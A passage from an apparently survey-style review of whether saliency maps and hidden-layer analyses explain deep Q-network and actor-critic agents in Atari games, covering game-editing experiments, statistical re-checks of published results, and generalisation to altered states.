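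Guo and colleagues also used gaze to diagnose mistakes. They took 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps matched human gaze less well than usual on these frames, and the researchers concluded that the agents had failed to notice important objects. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the match was better than usual, so they attributed the mistakes to poor decisions instead. In one frame, the map highlighted both Pac-Man and the ghost that the agent was about to run into.

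This is a reasonable way to sort failures for further study, but it assumes that an agent needs to see what people look at. An agent could also be sensitive to a ghost's pixels without representing the ghost as dangerous, and the resulting failure would look like a bad decision. The researchers recommend testing such ideas by altering the game.

Guo and colleagues included value-based agents only in a short final check. They compared three to five ready-made models each of DQN, C51, Rainbow (another descendant of DQN), A2C and two evolutionary methods. Across five games, the correlation between an agent's score and its saliency maps' similarity to human gaze averaged 0.63. This compares algorithms with one another, so it doesn't show that a DQN improves as its maps become more similar to human gaze.

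### Training agents on their own saliency maps

If saliency maps identify the pixels that matter, they might also help to train better agents. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*. They used soft actor-critic agents, which estimate Q-values but choose among continuous actions with a separate network. They did not test their method, called saliency-guided Q-networks, on a DQN.

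During training, the program makes a gradient-based map for the current input, keeps the highest-scoring pixels and blacks out the rest. It then adds a penalty if the Q-value changes:

$$L = L_Q + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s\odot M,a)\big)^2\right]$$

*L*_Q is the usual training loss, *M* is a mask with a 1 for each pixel to keep and a 0 for the others, and λ weights the penalty. If the Q-value is 10 on the full image and 7 on the masked one, the squared difference is 9. The network can reduce this difference by relying less on the pixels outside the mask. Separately, the network receives the image blended with an unrelated photograph and has to predict the original image's mask.

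Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated control tasks with a plain background, then tested them with videos in the background. In the harder test, which also replaced the ground and the shadows, their agents averaged 748 points, while the best rival method averaged 468 and ordinary soft actor-critic averaged 125.

These results give the maps some support. On the training background, agents trained with the penalty did better than ordinary ones in four of the five tasks. The penalty should have made them worse if the masks had regularly hidden pixels they needed. The method also partly answers the objection about impossible screens, because the network trains on masked images and so learns to respond sensibly to them.

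However, better generalisation doesn't show that the maps were accurate. The penalty trains the network to depend on whatever its map marks, so the map becomes more accurate because the network changes to fit it. Bertoin and colleagues say that the method relies on the early maps being "reasonably good", and the improved scores don't test that assumption separately.

Their results with each part of the method on its own also have other possible explanations. In the harder test, predicting the mask raised the average from 126 to 375. But SODA, a rival that uses similar blended images without a saliency map, reached 430, so much of the gain may have come from the photographs. The penalty alone raised the average to 362, which is better evidence for the masks, but hiding parts of an image can make a network more robust even if the parts are poorly chosen. Training another group of agents with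 random masks of the same size would show how much the saliency map adds.

A more recent method, described in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses the maps less directly, to help train the part of the network that processes images. The agents, which also have a separate network for choosing actions, train on recorded data without rewards and then face new tasks. The program masks each image using the gradient of an estimated Q-value, and the image-processing part learns to predict from the masked image what happens next and which action led to it. Sun and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on 16 control tasks. On one of them, value estimates tracked the actual returns much more closely with the new image-processing part than without it. But this part also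 learns to make the same predictions from unmasked images, which could improve the estimates without saliency.

Neither method provides much evidence about saliency maps of an ordinary DQN. Training on rewards alone does not penalize a DQN for having Q-values that depend on pixels a saliency map leaves unmarked, so its maps could be misleading even if those of a saliency-guided agent are accurate.

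## Does the saliency pattern follow the object when the game is altered?

If an agent has learned to look for a certain kind of object, the bright area on its saliency map should move when the object moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this by editing games of Breakout and Amidar. All three of their case studies used A2C agents, which are actor-critic agents, not DQNs. They trained the agents for 40 million iterations with the default settings of a standard software library, and made gradient, blurring and object maps of the same edited states. They formed their hypotheses by watching several episodes with the maps and noting behaviour that was unusual, interesting or already popular with other researchers.

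### Editing a game with ToyBox

The experiments use ToyBox, a set of editable copies of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders that Tosch and colleagues wrote. ToyBox keeps a labelled record of each game, with one part for settings that normally stay fixed during a game, such as how the enemies move, and another for whatever can change between frames. The standard Atari software runs the original program, whose memory is unlabelled bytes, so an experimenter who wants to move a brick first has to work out which bytes store it.

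The copies are not exact, because the source code of the originals isn't available. Tosch and colleagues checked them by comparing how well agents played the originals and the copies. They trained ten agents with each of three actor-critic algorithms and tested every agent over 30 games. In Breakout and Amidar, scores were similar in both versions, and the agents ranked in roughly the same order. The Space Invaders scores weren't comparable, because the copy has only the first level.

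### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

The first hypothesis was that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and aims the ball at it. On a frame from ordinary play, the blurring map was bright around a gap in the wall. Atrey and colleagues then made two altered versions of the frame, one with only the bricks mirrored and one with the ball and paddle mirrored as well. The second version is the fairer test, because when only the bricks are mirrored, the ball may no longer be heading for the gap, and that alone could make the gap lose saliency.

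The bright area did not carry over to the new gap in either version, and both its shape and intensity changed. They also shifted the bricks sideways by various distances, then shifted the bricks, ball and paddle to the left together. The saliency around the tunnel still depended on where the tunnel was. They concluded that the bright area in the original frame was due neither to the presence of a tunnel nor to the relative positions of the ball, paddle and tunnel.

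Some algebra shows what follows from this. Let *mI* be the mirror image of the input *I*, and let *P* swap the network's outputs for moving left and moving right. A network that treats the two sides alike satisfies:

$$\pi_u(mI) = P\,\pi_u(I)$$

Blurring the mirrored frame at the mirrored position gives the mirror image of the original blurred frame, *mI*′. The saliency there is:

$$\tfrac12\left\lVert \pi_u(mI)-\pi_u(mI')\right\rVert^2 = \tfrac12\left\lVert P\big(\pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I')\big)\right\rVert^2 = \tfrac12\left\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I')\right\rVert^2$$

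The last step holds because swapping two numbers doesn't change the sum of their squares. So if the whole input is mirrored, including the earlier frames that show which way the ball is moving, a network that treats both sides alike must produce mirrored maps. If the maps are not mirror images, the network treats the two sides differently.

This finding is about the agent and isn't evidence that the map is inaccurate. If a network responds differently to the left and right sides of the screen, an accurate saliency map will also differ between the two sides.

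### The assumption that a policy treats mirrored boards alike

Atrey and colleagues explicitly assume that learned policies "should be semantically invariant" when an experimenter manipulates the game, meaning that the agent should respond to a tunnel as a tunnel wherever it is. Nothing in the training of these agents enforces this invariance, though it is reasonable to expect it of a person who understands Breakout.

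The convolutional filters respond to the same local pattern anywhere on the screen, but the layer after them has separate weights for each location, so a gap on the left and a gap on the right affect the output through different weights. Training adjusts these weights using only boards the agent has reached in its own games. An agent that always tunnels on one side therefore gets little practice with a gap on the other. The mirrored board can occur in the game, unlike a blurred frame, but it may differ almost as much from the network's training data.

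The test therefore counts against the general claim about tunnels, but not against the narrower claim that the agent aims at tunnels in their usual place. Atrey and colleagues observe this distinction in one caption, where they write that the hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels", which leaves open that it holds for some. Most claims about tunnelling are about agents playing the ordinary game, so the narrower claim may be enough for them, although it describes a much less impressive skill.

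An agent might also send the ball to a particular spot regardless of what is there. The saliency maps can't show whether it does, because the hypothesis is partly about behaviour and the Breakout test did not measure where the ball went. Tosch and colleagues had measured something close to this in an earlier paper, using two PPO agents, which are also actor-critic. For each brick in the wall, they removed the rest of its column, so that only that brick stood between the ball and a finished tunnel. They counted the steps until the agent removed the brick, over 30 trials with one life and the equivalent of four minutes each.

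The median time ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. The agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, while the one trained for 50 million tended to send it to the centre column. Tosch and colleagues concluded that the agents were "only good at making one specific tunnel" and hit the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like.

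In a related test, they left a single brick on the board. The agent with more training removed the brick quickly from more positions, but the time it took showed no symmetry or other obvious pattern across the wall. They suspected that the agents had got better at hitting some places than others, and suggested that an agent might not be targeting the ball at all.

These results make the favourite-spot explanation more likely than the idea that the agents aim at familiar tunnels, at least for the two PPO agents. A more direct test would be to fill in an agent's usual tunnel and see whether the agent still sends the ball there.

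### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player's figure was almost always salient, as expected. Surprisingly, the displayed score was salient just as often. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or that it might use the score to look up its next move. Looking up moves this way could work because Amidar is deterministic, so the score indicates how far the game has progressed. They tested the hypothesis that the agent uses the score to guide its movement around the board, and so follows similar paths from game to game.

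They edited the display in four ways and ran 50 samples of each, recording the first 1,000 steps. At every step they measured the reward so far and the average saliency in a box of 25 by 15 pixels around the score. They then correlated the two differences from an unedited game, one in reward and one in saliency:

| Edit | What the display showed | Object maps | Blurring maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
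| Intermittent reset | back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Random varying | a new number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | one number from 0 to 200 throughout | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Decremented | 3,000 at first, then 1 to 20 lower at each step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four edits changed the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early. Atrey and colleagues identify the two edits that scrambled the order of the scores as the ones that damaged its play. But the saliency of the display stayed close to its usual course under every edit. The researchers concluded that saliency underdetermines behaviour, since similar maps accompanied both good and bad play.

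The paper's main text describes the correlations for object maps as insignificant for all but one edit, but in the appendix three of the four are highly significant, with *p*-values from about 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.00015. Only the correlation for the fixed score is not (*p* = 0.20). These *p*-values are not very informative, though, because their calculation assumes that 1,000 consecutive steps are independent observations, and each step of a game closely resembles the one before.

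Early deaths may also have raised the correlations. When an agent died before step 1,000, Atrey and colleagues carried its last reward forward and set the saliency to zero. Both were then lower than usual, which would produce a positive correlation even if reward and saliency were unrelated during play. The relationship is weak in any case, since a correlation of 0.274 means one quantity accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation in the other. The blurring maps also give correlations of the opposite sign.

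The experiment is weaker evidence against saliency maps than this suggests. According to the maps, the network's output depended on the score display, and changing the display did change how the agent played. There is also no reason to expect the saliency to drop when the display is wrong. An agent that relies on a display does so even when the number is incorrect, much as a driver still looks at a faulty speedometer.

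The maps could not show how the agent used the score, but the edits give some evidence. An agent that looked up its next move from the score should also get lost when the score is fixed or counts down from 3,000. These edits apparently did less harm than resets and random numbers, which is evidence against a simple lookup table but doesn't establish what the agent does instead.

Other researchers have also found that saliency maps can highlight score displays, and have confirmed that these displays matter. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues used blurring to make saliency maps of an agent playing Sonic the Hedgehog. The agent was a policy network, not a DQN, trained on 47 levels with rewards for moving right. The maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner, as well as clouds and other background objects. Song and colleagues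 also trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

They also blacked out the scoreboard during training and tested the agents on 11 levels they had not seen. The average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where the standard deviation between runs was 40. The scoreboard was a shortcut, a cue that predicts reward in the training levels but fails when the game changes. The researchers got this idea from the saliency map and confirmed it by retraining the agents.

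The importance of a score display can depend on a detail of the game that saliency maps don't show. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict the reward from the screen, not to play. The blurring maps highlighted the ball in Breakout but the score display in Seaquest. They differed because Breakout updates its display one step after the reward, while Seaquest updates its display at the same step, so the Seaquest network only has to detect that the digits have changed.

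When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the predictions for Breakout stayed accurate and those for Seaquest became much noisier, as the maps had suggested. But an agent trained on the noisy Seaquest predictions still played somewhat comparably, so the maps did not show how much the change would affect play.

### Moving the enemies in Amidar

The third hypothesis was that enemies are salient because the agent has learned to look for nearby ones, and that this lets it avoid collisions. Atrey and colleagues had noticed that enemies seemed brighter when close to the player. To check this, they recorded 1,000 frames of one episode and measured each enemy's saliency on the object maps and its distance from the player (horizontal plus vertical). They then moved the salient enemies closer to or farther from the player and measured their saliency again.

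If the hypothesis is right, saliency should fall as distance rises, which would give negative slopes and correlations. These are their results for the object maps:

| Enemy | Slope, observed | *r*, observed | *p*, observed | Slope, moved | *r*, moved | *p*, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 | −0.036 | 0.26 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −0.001 | −0.298 | 0.35 | 0.013 | 0.039 | 0.68 |
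| 3 | 0.004 | 0.119 | 0.00016 | −0.008 | −0.022 | 0.79 |
| 4 | −0.008 | −0.275 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | −0.011 | −0.028 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.13 | −0.033 | −0.063 | 0.47 |

In the table, the observed correlations between saliency and distance for enemies 3 and 4 are small but significant, and they have opposite signs. Enemy 4 was more salient when it was close, as the hypothesis predicts, while enemy 3 was more salient when it was far away. These results don't quite support Atrey and colleagues' statement that there is clearly no correlation.

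The figures for enemy 2 can't both be right. The *p*-value of a correlation depends on its size and the number of observations *n*, through the statistic:

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

With 1,000 frames, a correlation of −0.298 gives a *t* of about −9.9 and a *p*-value below 10⁻²⁰, not 0.35. A correlation of −0.0298 would give a *t* of −0.94 and a *p*-value of 0.35, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. If it is, the saliency of enemy 2 had almost no relation to its distance.

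The appendix results for the other two kinds of map contradict the main text more seriously. The main text reports no correlation for them either, but in the blurring maps all five observed correlations are negative, between −0.19 and −0.32, with *p*-values of about 10⁻⁹ or less. In the gradient maps, all five are negative but weaker, and four are significant. So the impression that nearby enemies are brighter was correct for ordinary play, although distance accounts for only 4% to 10% of the variation in the blurring maps.

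The effect mostly disappeared when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves. In the blurring maps, only enemy 1 still had a significant correlation (−0.126, *p* = 0.01), and the correlations for the other four ranged from −0.008 to 0.132. For the gradient maps, the appendix lists zero for every slope, correlation and *p*-value. A correlation of zero should have a *p*-value of 1, so either the saliency did not vary or the calculation failed. The zeros are better treated as missing data than as a sign that distance has no effect, which is how Atrey and colleagues interpret them.

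The samples for the moved enemies were also smaller, because the edit applied only to enemies that were salient at the time. The correlations and *p*-values for the object maps imply roughly 110 to 150 observations for each of enemies 2 to 5. With 130 observations, a correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be significant at the 5% level. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one observed for enemy 3, but would probably have detected one as large as enemy 4's.

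With these corrections, the case study makes a stronger case for experiments than the published account suggests. In ordinary play, the blurring maps show a link between distance and saliency, but most of this link vanished when the experimenters changed the distance themselves. Something else may affect both distance and saliency. Tosch and colleagues note that the enemies in Amidar start far from the player and close in as the game goes on, so anything that makes enemies more salient late in the game would produce this link. Alternatively, the edit may have disrupted the network's response, since an enemy that has just been moved across the board may appear to have jumped from its place in the earlier frames.

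As in Breakout, the saliency test did not measure the behaviour that the hypothesis predicts. Tosch and colleagues had changed how enemies move to test whether an A2C agent avoids them. They replaced the enemies' usual timetable with a simple rule based on bouncing off the edges of the board, random turns at every junction, or chasing the player on sight.

When all the enemies started close to the player, the agent did surprisingly well, but only because it used its jumps, which let the player pass enemies safely. Without jumps, it died quickly under every rule except the timetable. Tosch and colleagues concluded that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

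An agent that has memorised the enemies' paths doesn't need to check how close they are, so saliency that hardly depends on distance may accurately reflect how it chooses actions. Memorisation could also explain why the score is so bright, because in a deterministic game the score roughly indicates how much time has passed, which determines where the enemies are. Training agents on a version where enemies turn at random would test this idea. If it is right, their maps should highlight the score less and nearby enemies more.

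### Judging by eye, and the missing tests on DQNs

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) object in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that Atrey and colleagues still relied on inspecting saliency maps by eye, both to form their hypotheses and to verify them. This is a fair criticism of the Breakout study, which presents its results as pictures for the reader to compare. It is only partly fair of the Amidar studies, which also began with someone watching maps but tested the hypotheses with measurements. Readers can recheck those numbers and catch errors such as the misplaced decimal point.

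The Breakout comparison would be easy to measure. A researcher could mirror the saliency map of the original board, correlate it with the map of the mirrored board, and repeat this for several hundred boards. Correlating the maps of neighbouring frames from ordinary play would indicate the highest correlation to expect. The test should also include several agents, because Tosch and colleagues' two PPO agents preferred different parts of the wall.

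Nobody appears to have repeated these case studies on a DQN or any other value-based agent. Maier and colleagues still cite the mirrored wall in 2026 as evidence that popular explanations of Atari agents fail, but they report no new test. Huber and colleagues used DQNs on four games, but they altered pixels, not the game state. The closest experiment on DQNs is the recoloured-brick test in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which measured the loss of reward, not whether saliency follows bricks that move.

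Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared maps of dueling double DQNs and A3C agents on Breakout and Seaquest. They independently confirmed one reading of a map, though without editing the games. A variant of their dueling network was scoring over 3,000 points, so nothing seemed wrong. The map of its advantage stream looked sensible, but the map of its value stream was strong but chaotic. This led them to find two programming errors, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how the two streams merged. Such errors are much easier to confirm than an agent's strategy, because one can read the code.

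Repeating the case studies on DQNs would not be difficult. ToyBox is open-source, and Maier and colleagues list two newer collections of Atari environments, OCAtari and JAXAtari, that also give researchers access to the objects in a game.

A DQN would even allow a more direct version of the mirror test, because its outputs are values that one can compare without a saliency map. If the network treats the two sides alike, then for a state *s* and its mirror image *ms*:

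$$Q(ms,\text{left}) = Q(s,\text{right}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q(ms,\text{right}) = Q(s,\text{left})$$

Suppose the Q-values on the original board are 5.0 for left and 5.2 for right. On the mirrored board they should be 5.2 for left and 5.0 for right. If they are 3.2 for left and 3.0 for right instead, the agent still makes the correct mirrored move, by the same margin, but predicts less reward on the unfamiliar board. The saliency around the tunnel could then change a great deal even though the agent aims at the new tunnel just as it did at the old one. This is because saliency also depends on the state-value. If the Q-values stay at 5.0 for left and 5.2 for right, the agent has not adjusted to the change and moves the wrong way.

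## Do Q-networks recognise slightly altered game states?

Cluster plots seem to show that a DQN groups game states by what is happening in the game, such as carving a tunnel or running low on oxygen. If so, a small change that hardly affects the best way to play should leave a state near its old neighbours in the hidden layer. Witty and colleagues tested this in 2018 with their editable copy of Amidar and published a journal version in November 2021. Their main agent was a dueling network trained with the double-DQN target and a replay buffer that favours surprising experiences. The results therefore apply to a value-based agent, unlike the case studies with A2C.

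### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Researchers usually test a network on data they kept out of its training. This works poorly for game-playing agents, because an agent produces its own training data. One that has explored only a small part of the game could do well on held-out data from that part. Witty and colleagues instead sort game states by how an agent could get to them:

- On-policy states are those the trained agent reaches by following its own policy from the usual start.
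- Off-policy states are those it doesn't reach this way, although a different policy would.
- Unreachable states are valid positions that no policy can reach from the usual start.

In symbols, if *S* is the set of all valid states:

$$S_{\text{off}} = S_{\text{reachable}}\setminus S_{\text{on}}, \qquad S_{\text{unreachable}} = S\setminus S_{\text{reachable}}$$

A state is reachable if its probability is above some small threshold. It is valid if the rules of the game determine what happens next, so a screen of random pixels is invalid. An Amidar board with one stretch of track already filled in before the player has moved is unreachable but valid, because the game can continue normally from it.

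A high score in ordinary play shows only that an agent does well in on-policy states, which Witty and colleagues call repetition. They call success in off-policy states interpolation and success in unreachable states extrapolation. An agent may have seen an off-policy state while exploring, but it can't have seen an unreachable one, so the tester doesn't need a record of its training to know that the state is new.

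### Five edits to Amidar

Witty and colleagues produced off-policy states in three ways. They let the agent play for 100 to 900 steps and then made it take 10 or 20 random actions, or they gave it control partway through a game that a person or a differently trained agent had started. For unreachable states, they made one of five edits before the game began. They also trained a separate benchmark agent on each kind of edited board, to see how much reward an agent used to such boards could earn:

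| Edit | What changed | Benchmark agent's reward, relative to the main agent on the normal game |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies removed | one to four enemies, chosen at random | 14% |
| Enemy shifted | one enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Segment added | one new vertical stretch of track | 94% |
| Segments filled | one to four stretches already filled in | 77% |
| Player moved | a random starting place, not right next to an enemy | 90% |

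Four of the benchmark agents did nearly as well as the main agent does on the normal game, so those edits don't make the game much harder. The exception is strange, because removing enemies should make Amidar easier. That agent presumably trained badly, so its score is a poor measure of how well an agent could do on that version of the game.

The researchers used two measures. One was the total reward from the edited state to the end of the game. The other was the value-estimate error:

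$$\mathrm{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

Here *v̂(s)* is the return the network predicts, and *v*_π(*s*) is the return the agent gets from that state. If the network predicts 12 and the agent gets 3, the error is 9. The second measure is useful because a low reward doesn't always mean the agent chose badly. In a position where every move ends in death, a good network would still predict a return close to zero.

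In one example, Witty and colleagues filled in a single stretch of track. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its total reward fell about tenfold. Filling in stretches and moving the player hurt performance the most overall. After these edits, the agent mostly stood still, and it often died without covering any track.

The network also overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states, whereas its errors in the normal game were small and about equally often positive and negative. Across the experiments, the error was largest where the reward was lowest. Witty and colleagues took this as a sign that choosing good actions and estimating values correctly go together. Part of the pattern is automatic, though, because if the network keeps predicting 12 while the actual return falls from 12 to 3, the error rises from 0 to 9. The researchers also divided each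 error by the reward in the same condition, which exaggerates the pattern. The useful finding is that the predictions stayed too high in positions where the agent was about to fail.

DQNs fail in this way on games other than Amidar too. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained ordinary DQNs on the default versions of four Atari games and tested them on other versions that the games' developers had included. One version of Freeway differs only in that some cars speed up and slow down. The DQNs averaged 15.8 points on it, compared with 29.9 for DQNs trained on that version from scratch. On two harder versions of Freeway, scores rose and then fell as training continued, the usual sign of overfitting. Penalising large weights and randomly switching off units during training raised the average of 15.8 to 20.6, but training from scratch still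 worked better on most of the versions tested. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, found that DQN and C51 agents lose much of their score even on simplified versions of their games.

### What a large distance in the hidden layer means

Low rewards alone don't show what happened inside the network, so Witty and colleagues also recorded the activations of its last hidden layer. They used these to measure how far the edited states were from the states seen in training. The distances were largest for filled segments and moved players, the two edits that had hurt play most. The researchers concluded that the agent does not "recognize" these states.

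Filling segments changes only a few stretches of track, yet this result contradicts the prediction, because a state far from all the training states can't be close to its old neighbours. Moving the player is a less clear case because it changes what the agent should do. The state ought to move away from the usual starting position and towards states with the player in the new place.

The large distances and the high value estimates may seem to conflict, since a network that treats a state as unfamiliar might be expected to value it differently. But the Q-values are weighted sums of the activations, so for an original state *s* and its edited version *s′*:

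$$Q(s',a)-Q(s,a) = w_a^{\top}\big(h(s')-h(s)\big)$$

Only movement in the direction of the weights *w*ₐ changes the Q-value. Suppose a layer has two units with weights 1 and 0. The activations (3, 0) and (3, 8) are far apart, but both give a Q-value of 3. Distant states can therefore have similar Q-values, as nearby states must under the bound given earlier.

Value estimates don't always stay high in unfamiliar states. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) tested soft actor-critic agents, which control simulated robots, by starting them in states that other agents had reached. Their Q-values were lower in states where they went on to fail than in states where they succeeded. Even where they succeeded, the Q-values were far lower than in the states they normally reached. These agents have a separate network for choosing actions, so DQNs may behave differently.

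The distances undermine an inference that readers of cluster plots easily make, that if a network groups certain states together, it has a concept that would also cover new cases. They don't show that a plot misdescribes the familiar states it was made from, because a network could group ordinary Amidar positions sensibly and still have no suitable place for a board it could never have seen. An experimenter could investigate the inference further by checking which familiar state is nearest to each edited one. If it is usually the unedited version of the same position, the network has kept something of the position's meaning, even if the distance is large.

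Newer evidence suggests that Q-networks do group familiar states in a meaningful way. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained a DQN and a PPO agent on images of a maze, using the same network design up to the output layer. They then compared the activations for pairs of states. Some pairs were equivalent in the sense that a transformation *g* turns one into the other without changing the task:

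$$P(s,a,s') = P(gs,\,ga,\,gs'), \qquad r(s,a) = r(gs,\,ga)$$

Here *P* is the probability of moving from *s* to *s′* after action *a*. In an idealised game of Breakout, *g* could mirror the board and swap left with right. In other pairs, both states had the same best action.

The DQN gave similar activations to equivalent states but not to states that merely shared a best action. PPO did the opposite. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were also equivalent, so overlap between the two kinds of pair is too small to explain these results. Halvagal and colleagues also trained a value-based agent that, like PPO, learns only from its current policy's play. It grouped states as the DQN did, so the cause is probably what the agents learn to predict rather than how they collect data. They found the same pattern in Pong, where they treated mirrored screens as approximately equivalent.

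This is some reason to doubt that a DQN would fail on mirrored Breakout boards as the A2C agents did. But the DQN in the maze may have grouped the states by value rather than by structure. Equivalent states have the same value, and Halvagal and colleagues attribute the result to the DQN's good encoding of values. The agents could also visit all of the maze states in the ordinary task, so the experiment supports descriptions of familiar states but doesn't show what happens to an altered one.

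### Networks that overlook a change

Witty and colleagues mention that a network could also fail in the opposite way, by conflating states that differ in an important respect. It would then wrongly place an altered state close to the neighbours it had before the change.

This seems to have happened in the network that Annasamy and Sycara built to be easier to interpret, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2019. It turns the screen into a list of 256 numbers, *h(s)*, and compares this with its memory of learned reference points, called keys. Key *h*ᵢᵃ belongs to action *a* and stands for a return of *v*ᵢ. The more closely the screen matches a key, the more attention the key gets:

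$$w_i^a(s) = \frac{\exp\!\big(h(s)\cdot h_i^a\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(h(s)\cdot h_j^a\big)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i^a(s)\,v_i$$

If the network assigns a screen attention weights of 0.8 on a key with a value of 25 and 0.2 on a key with a value of 10, the Q-value is 22. The keys are cluster centres that the network learns. Training also includes one penalty that makes different screens use different keys and another that makes it possible to rebuild the screen from *h(s)*.

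On t-SNE plots of three games, states with a predicted return of 25 formed neat clusters by action, with the keys among them. The activations of an ordinary double DQN playing Ms. Pacman were much harder to separate. The clusters are neat partly because training pulls each state towards a few keys. The agent trained this way still outscored the double DQN in Ms. Pacman, averaging 6,132 points after 10 million frames, compared with 2,251.

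These tidy clusters did not help the agent cope with altered games. As described earlier, it ignored an extra pellet placed beside its usual route, and it kept shooting from the left when the triangle of alien ships was upside down. Annasamy and Sycara concluded that it had overfitted to the trajectories it saw in training. In the pellet test, the agent's attention at first showed extreme confidence in its usual actions, which suggested to them that the extra pellet had probably not registered in *h(s)*. Both agents played badly, although filling a segment in Witty and colleagues' experiment moved the state far from anything familiar, while the extra pellet apparently hardly moved it.

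The evidence for memorisation is suggestive but inconclusive. Annasamy and Sycara write that if the images rebuilt from the keys had predicted 80% to 90% of the agent's actions, it would have indicated that the agent memorises arrangements of objects. The images predicted far fewer, though they point out that the reconstructions may be poor. They also give a plausible reason to expect shallow features, which is that training rewards a network for getting the Q-values right on the screens it sees, so it does not need to learn how objects interact if simpler cues are enough.

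Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) explain in *Bad Habits* how an agent's own routine can create such cues. In one of their mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to go to the goal of the same colour. Once it always takes one path after green and another after purple, it can tell the colour from its location and no longer needs to remember the signal. They then added ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other. An agent that relies on location goes to the wrong goal after being pushed, because it treats two different situations as the same.

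PPO agents developed this fault, but DQNs with a replay buffer of 100,000 entries did not. DQNs with only 10,000 entries did, because a small buffer soon holds only the latest routine. Keeping at least 10% of actions random throughout training, instead of letting the share fall to zero, fixed the problem even with the small buffer. But in the recoloured-brick experiment in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, DQNs with large buffers were more fragile. A large buffer may protect an agent against being pushed off its usual path but not against a change in how objects look.

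In *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer*, Sathish, Goyal and Diddigi (2025) report that an ordinary DQN can produce highly correlated activations for different states. This need not harm the DQN, because its output weights adjust during training, but it makes the activations harder to reuse for a new task. The researchers therefore added a penalty on such correlations.

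A network may still distinguish states whose activations are highly correlated. For example, the activations (10, 0, 1) and (10, 1, 0) have a correlation of 0.98 because they share a large first number, but a weighted sum can easily separate them. Halvagal and colleagues subtracted the average activations before comparing states, which removes anything that all states share. t-SNE also ignores a shared component, because it uses the distances between states.

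### Random openings and wider exploration

If narrow experience makes an agent fragile, broader experience should help. Witty and colleagues tried several changes to training, and the most effective was to begin every training game with 50 random actions. The resulting agent beat the standard one in every condition, earning almost twice as much reward on all five kinds of edited board and in the positions taken from human games. With a shifted enemy, it did nearly as well as the benchmark agent trained on such boards. Halving the size of the fully connected layers also helped, but training until the reward stopped rising made the agent slightly worse on altered boards.

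Where the standard agent had lost nine tenths of its reward, a doubling would bring it back to only about a fifth of its normal score. It's also unclear what the random openings changed inside the network. Witty and colleagues froze each agent's convolutional layers and retrained the rest on a version of Amidar where the enemies follow different rules. The agents with random openings had no consistent advantage there, so their improvement may have come from the later layers rather than from more general features in the convolutional layers.

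Exploration can help an agent generalise even when there are no features to learn. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) trained agents on a grid of 25 squares, using a table of Q-values instead of a network. The agents always started in one corner during training and in another during testing. Those that explored by occasionally acting at random learned the training route but often did badly from the new corner, while those that deliberately tried actions they had rarely taken found the best route from both. Failure in an off-policy state is therefore weak evidence of a bad representation, because the agent may never have learned the values there.

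The same researchers then built a version of QR-DQN that explores where several estimates of the return disagree. It was the first value-based method to match the best results on Procgen and Crafter, two benchmarks that generate new game levels. Value-based agents had previously lagged behind actor-critic agents on such games, so Witty and colleagues' results don't establish a fixed limit on Q-networks.

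A table can't help with a state the agent could not reach in training, because it has no learned entry for that state. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) tested DQNs on this harder problem, using a grid of four rooms where the doorways and the goal vary. The DQNs trained on 200 layouts and were tested on 200 others that they could not have reached in training. Each training game began with a period of pure exploration of random length, similar to the random openings in Amidar, and the agent learned only from what happened afterwards. This clearly improved the DQNs' results on the new layouts.

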